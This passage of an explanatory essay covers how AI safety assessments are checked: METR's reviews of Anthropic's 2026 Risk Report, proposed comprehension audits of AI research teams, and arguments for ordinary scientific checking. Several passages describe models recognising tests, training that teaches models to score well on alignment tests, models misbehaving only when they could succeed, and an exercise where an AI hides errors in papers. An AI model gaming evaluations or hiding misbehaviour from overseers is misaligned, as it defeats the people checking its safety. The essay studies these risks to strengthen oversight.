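Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods for dividing judgements don't handle correlated evidence well. Prover-estimator debate partly addresses this, since the estimator gives a joint probability for all the subclaims in a round and the definition of stability allows for any pattern of correlation. But its guarantee applies to yes-or-no questions with a right answer, whereas a safety assessment is itself a probability. The estimator also can't account for an assumption nobody has thought of.

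### METR's review of a safety assessment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is a real example of this kind of assessment. It was published in August and is 186 pages long, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Its case that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goals has eight main claims. These include that the models probably aren't hiding strong abilities and that Anthropic has considered the right threats.

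The third claim is that severe, undetected misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the way it trained the current models, and tests of the finished models. It concludes from two of these that such misalignment is "unlikely" and from the other two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Four moderately reassuring arguments can justify a very reassuring conclusion if they could fail only separately, but they justify much less if they could all fail together. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which concerns the same assumption as the ten-study example.

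METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree that the risk from Anthropic's models was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training convinced them. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

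The reason a model is safe affects how long that conclusion will hold. If it is safe because it has good goals and good safeguards, a more capable successor with the same training might be safe too. But if it is safe because it isn't capable enough to do much damage, the argument gets weaker with every new model. The physics students' rule about forces had the same problem, since it gave the right answer only at constant speed.

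A grader that compared only the two verdicts would have recorded agreement between Anthropic and METR. It would have done the same for METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers a different part of the report. The reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from AI systems doing AI research was low for the models of mid-July, but they also thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

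The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact it. The company made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outside reader couldn't have found that omission by checking the published claims.

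Even a reviewer with full access would have no settled method for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. If it has, the good scores could all be misleading for the same reason.

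### Auditing what the researchers understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which check whether the people responsible for a piece of AI research understand it. Independent experts choose a piece of work, study it, and then question the staff responsible, as examiners question a student about a thesis. The staff may use AI tools to find and display their work but not to answer the questions.

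Anthropic, OpenAI and Google say that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic also reported that, as of August 2026, its Claude models led 26% of its research and development work. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result, though a person can approve a result without understanding it.

The required understanding has three tiers:

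| Tier | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the software behaves, and the decisions made during the research |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited understanding | How the model works internally and the root causes of its behaviour |

The lowest tier exists because nobody fully understands how large AI models work, so it would be unreasonable to fail a team for that. The team can pass as a group, as long as at least one member can answer questions on each important aspect. A team passes, passes on condition that it fixes certain gaps, or fails. If it fails, the company has to pause the release of anything that depends on the work until the team can show that it understands the work. Repeated failures would lead to stronger measures, such as withdrawing earlier releases.

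The auditors give short notice and ask what the team understood when it approved the work, so that people can't pass by studying the night before. They can also ask follow-up questions. In one of Bodkin and colleagues' invented examples, a team answers questions about the overall design well, and only a follow-up question exposes the gap in its understanding. Asking students to explain their answers exposes the same kind of gap.

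Auditors don't need to examine everything. If a fraction f of projects would fail and the auditors choose n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 10% of projects would fail, 22 audits give a 90% chance of finding at least one failure, assuming that an audit always recognises one. If auditors missed half of the failures, each audit would have a 5% chance of finding one, and they would need 45 audits for the same 90% chance.

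Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial with 22 audits would take two full-time auditors about three months. That is roughly 1,000 hours of scarce expert time, or about 45 hours per audit, plus 150 hours of the company's time. These figures exclude the work of training the auditors and giving them access. Nobody has yet tried the audits.

The main evidence that checks for conceptual errors are needed comes from public software projects. Bodkin and colleagues compared human reviews of proposed code changes in early 2024 and mid-2026, across 224 organisations that work on AI. By mid-2026, reviewers' comments per line of code had fallen to 36% of the 2024 rate for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Among accounts that use automation to submit very large numbers of changes, the share with any human review fell from about 50% to below 30%.

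Reviewers could be leaving fewer comments per line because they are paying less attention. But the typical regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code as before, so reviewers may have been writing about as many comments in total and spreading them over more code. They may also have moved their discussions elsewhere or left routine problems to AI reviewers. Humans still reviewed about 80% of ordinary changes without detectable AI use, the same share as before. None of these figures measures understanding directly, and public projects may differ from the private work of AI companies.

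A more basic limitation is that a team can understand its work and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Under the grading rules, errors of scientific judgement "are not comprehension failures", although auditors should mention them in their recommendations. Findings and analysis, where many conceptual errors occur, are also in the middle tier, which requires only familiarity. A team that can explain every detail of the ten studies and knows that they share an assumption could pass even if it has badly underestimated the chance that the assumption is false.

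Audits could still help with that problem. An auditor who asks "What would have to be false for all ten results to be wrong?" might get the team to name an assumption that nobody had written down. The team that reported on Ms A would find it harder to defend its report if an auditor asked how many of the people who test positive are ill. The line between misunderstanding and bad judgement is unclear in both cases, and the rules will probably need examples from real audits to show where it falls.

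### The case for ordinary scientific checking

Oversight of AI research arguably doesn't need anything so elaborate. Science has always made progress despite undetected errors, because people build on each other's results and find out which ones fail. Bowkis and colleagues accept this for fields such as physics, where hypotheses are easy to test. Most AI research is also easy to test. If a new training method is supposed to make a model faster, other people can try it and measure the speed.

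Bowkis and colleagues object that a safety assessment may have to be right the first time. If it is too optimistic, the company might release a dangerous system before anyone discovers the mistake. But companies can sometimes learn from small failures first, by releasing a system to a few users and limiting what it can do. Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved. Companies should learn from mistakes this way, although their earlier checks hadn't prevented the incidents.

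The disagreement is largely about whether small failures resemble large ones. Bowkis and colleagues note that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to spot, because the models state their intentions or do something obviously deceptive. Experience with current models can't settle whether misbehaviour will be as easy to spot in more capable ones. If it is, people can correct their methods in time. If a capable model misbehaves only when it has a real chance of succeeding, good behaviour in earlier trials is much weaker evidence.

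Another argument is that AI systems can learn good judgement from tasks with measurable outcomes and apply it elsewhere. A model might become better at designing experiments by practising predicting their results. Bowkis and colleagues reply that this practice is only as good as the measurements. A model that learns to predict the results of a flawed honesty test has learned about the test, but not necessarily about honesty. They suggest checking progress by giving models research problems that people solved after the models' training data ended. The models can't have memorised the answers, and the researchers already know how the projects turned out.

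That approach works well when the right answer eventually becomes known. A clinic can use a reliable second test to check whether its advice about patients like Ms A was right. The approach is less useful for rare disasters, because usually nothing goes wrong after a safety assessment, whether it put the risk at 2 in a million or at 2%.

AI reviewers may also become good enough to make up for the limits of human ones. Bodkin and colleagues reject this for now, because nobody has proved that AI review is adequate. Human review wouldn't meet that standard either. The specialists who checked AI-written reports in their own fields became much more accurate with help from AI agents. A more sensible test would compare how many serious errors people, AI reviewers and mixed teams each find, and how many false alarms they raise.

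A comparison of AI reviewers and human experts would have to include errors that claim-by-claim checking can miss. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team has an AI system hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team looks for them with AI help. One hidden error could be a summary that treats several otherwise sound papers as independent evidence when they all rely on the same false assumption. AI reviewers that share the assumption might approve the summary, and so might human experts. If either group reliably caught the error, that would be much better evidence that ordinary checking is enough than a high score for finding wrong signs and invented citations.
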